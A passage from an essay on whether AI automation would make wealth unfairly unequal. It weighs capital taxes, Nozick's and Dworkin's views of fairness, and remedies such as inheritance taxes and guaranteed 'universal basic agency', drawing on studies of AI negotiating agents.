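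Capital could earn all the income without making budgets unequal, as long as everybody started with the same stake in every company, saved at the same rate and earned the same return. Trammell and Patel expect some people to save more than others, and the rich to earn higher returns by investing in private companies that are closed to small savers. Today, people who lose everything can start again from wages, and young people can catch up with their elders by working. In a fully automated economy they couldn't, so if one generation spent its wealth, its heirs would be permanently poor.

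Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100 per cent. Fast progress in AI makes existing machines obsolete quickly. If a machine loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want a return of 3 per cent, it has to earn 33 per cent a year to be worth building. For capital's share to approach 100 per cent while workers still earn something, new machines would have to keep earning that much however many already existed. If they don't, the share might stop at 70 or 80 per cent. Ownership would still matter far more to people's budgets than it does now.

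The newsletter's objection to the capital tax is more damaging. If savers insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, and the government takes half the return, they will stop adding machines until the return before tax rises to 10 per cent. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but not from saving less. Grants from the revenue could make up some of the loss.

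Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, but find the alternatives too weak. A flat tax on consumption would not penalise saving. But they expect capital to end up in few hands even if the government shared out the revenue equally. A tax on land and other natural resources would raise too little, because these now earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income.

### Is the divergence unfair?

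The American philosopher Robert Nozick would say that the resulting distribution is fair, provided people started with what was rightfully theirs and traded freely. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to imagine whatever distribution of money they think is just. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, so Nozick sees no injustice in the result. To preserve the original distribution, a government would have to keep interfering with what people do with their own money.

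Nozick's argument is awkward for defenders of the conditional reply, who also say that people may spend fair budgets as they like. If they accept his argument, they cannot object when Leila becomes much richer than Sam. Nozick would not have supported the first half of their plan, setting fair budgets, because he thought governments had no right to take justly acquired property, even to make budgets equal.

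The argument does not account for children. The fans agreed to pay Chamberlain, but their children did not agree to start life poorer than his. G. A. Cohen similarly objected that a large fortune also affects people who never took part in the trades that created it. Project Deal raises another doubt, because the fans knew what they were paying for, but the owner of the bike did not know that a stronger agent would have got her $27 more. She agreed to let an AI trade for her, and nobody defrauded her, so Nozick might still call the sale just. But her consent is weaker evidence than the fans' consent that the price was acceptable.

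Dworkin would treat the two versions of Sam differently. The first chose to spend more, so he has no complaint. The second fell behind because AI suits Leila's work better than his, which is mostly luck, and Dworkin would want to compensate him. On this view it is also unfair if a coin toss decides who gets the better agent, as it did in Project Deal. If Marta could afford the better agent and bought a coat instead, she is responsible for the worse deals that follow, but only if she had some idea of the difference between the agents.

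This view seems closer to what defenders of fair budgets want, but it is harder to apply. A tax office that sees Sam's $43,200 or $32,400 cannot easily tell how much of his shortfall is due to choice, just as it could not observe Nora's ability. It can identify some kinds of luck more easily, such as inheriting a fortune.

### Keeping budgets fair

One remedy is to give users new credits periodically, as in the virtual economy that Tomašev and colleagues propose. This works well if credits earn no return. If Leila starts with 1,000 credits and Sam with none, and both save the 100 they receive each month, she will have twice as many as he does after ten months but only 10 per cent more after a hundred.

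Regular grants work less well for money people can invest. If Leila and the Sam who earns 4 per cent each received $1,000 at the end of every year, she would have $339,000 after thirty years and he would have $88,500. She would be 3.8 times as rich as him, instead of 5.4 times without the grants, but the difference in dollars would be larger. New credits also do nothing about the money people have already earned with the old ones.

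A government could instead limit how much wealth people accumulate. Trammell and Patel suggest making rich people spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, but they admit that this amounts to a 100 per cent tax on saving above some level. Their proposal to tax large inheritances and add to small ones is better. They cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so an inheritance tax would reduce saving by less than a tax on living people's wealth would. It also falls on heirs, whose inheritance is a matter of luck on Dworkin's view. Limits on AI agents are riskier. Sharp and colleagues warn that capping the agents' power could hold back innovation, and that developers might leave small countries with overly burdensome rules.

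The third remedy is to guarantee everyone an agent of a certain standard. Sharp and colleagues call this "universal basic agency", by analogy with universal basic income. The government could run an agent itself or subsidise private ones, though people might find it hard to leave if it backed a single company. The law could require the agent to act only in its user's interest. The usual case for giving Marta money and letting her decide what to buy is weaker here, because the Project Deal participants apparently couldn't tell a good agent from a worse one.

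The standard could prevent the worst results without matching the best agent on the market. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, while mid-range models did so in 0.6 per cent. Victor could still buy a better agent than Marta's and would probably get somewhat better deals, but hers would rarely accept a deal that left her worse off than having no deal.

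Marta would also have to let the agent act for her. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three, with AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that could negotiate for them. Only access to the delegate clearly increased the groups' total gains, because people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions. Yet 44 per cent preferred the adviser and only 19 per cent the delegate.

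People may treat Marta's agent worse than they would treat her. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players with an AI label earned about 18 per cent less per round than players with a human label in the same group, even when the AI was supposed to be acting for a person. The gap was about half as large in groups where most players had the AI label, so it may shrink as agents become common. Until then, Marta might do better to speak to her landlord herself, using a case her agent has prepared.

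A guaranteed agent could raise Sam's return without taxing Leila's savings directly, though taxpayers would have to fund it. It would help him less if there is little in his work for AI to do. He would then need a way to invest in businesses like Leila's, and Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small savers to pool their money so that they earn the same returns as large investors. Neither measure would do much for a child whose parents left her nothing to invest. She would still need a grant at eighteen, and a tax on large inheritances would be one of the less harmful ways to pay for it.
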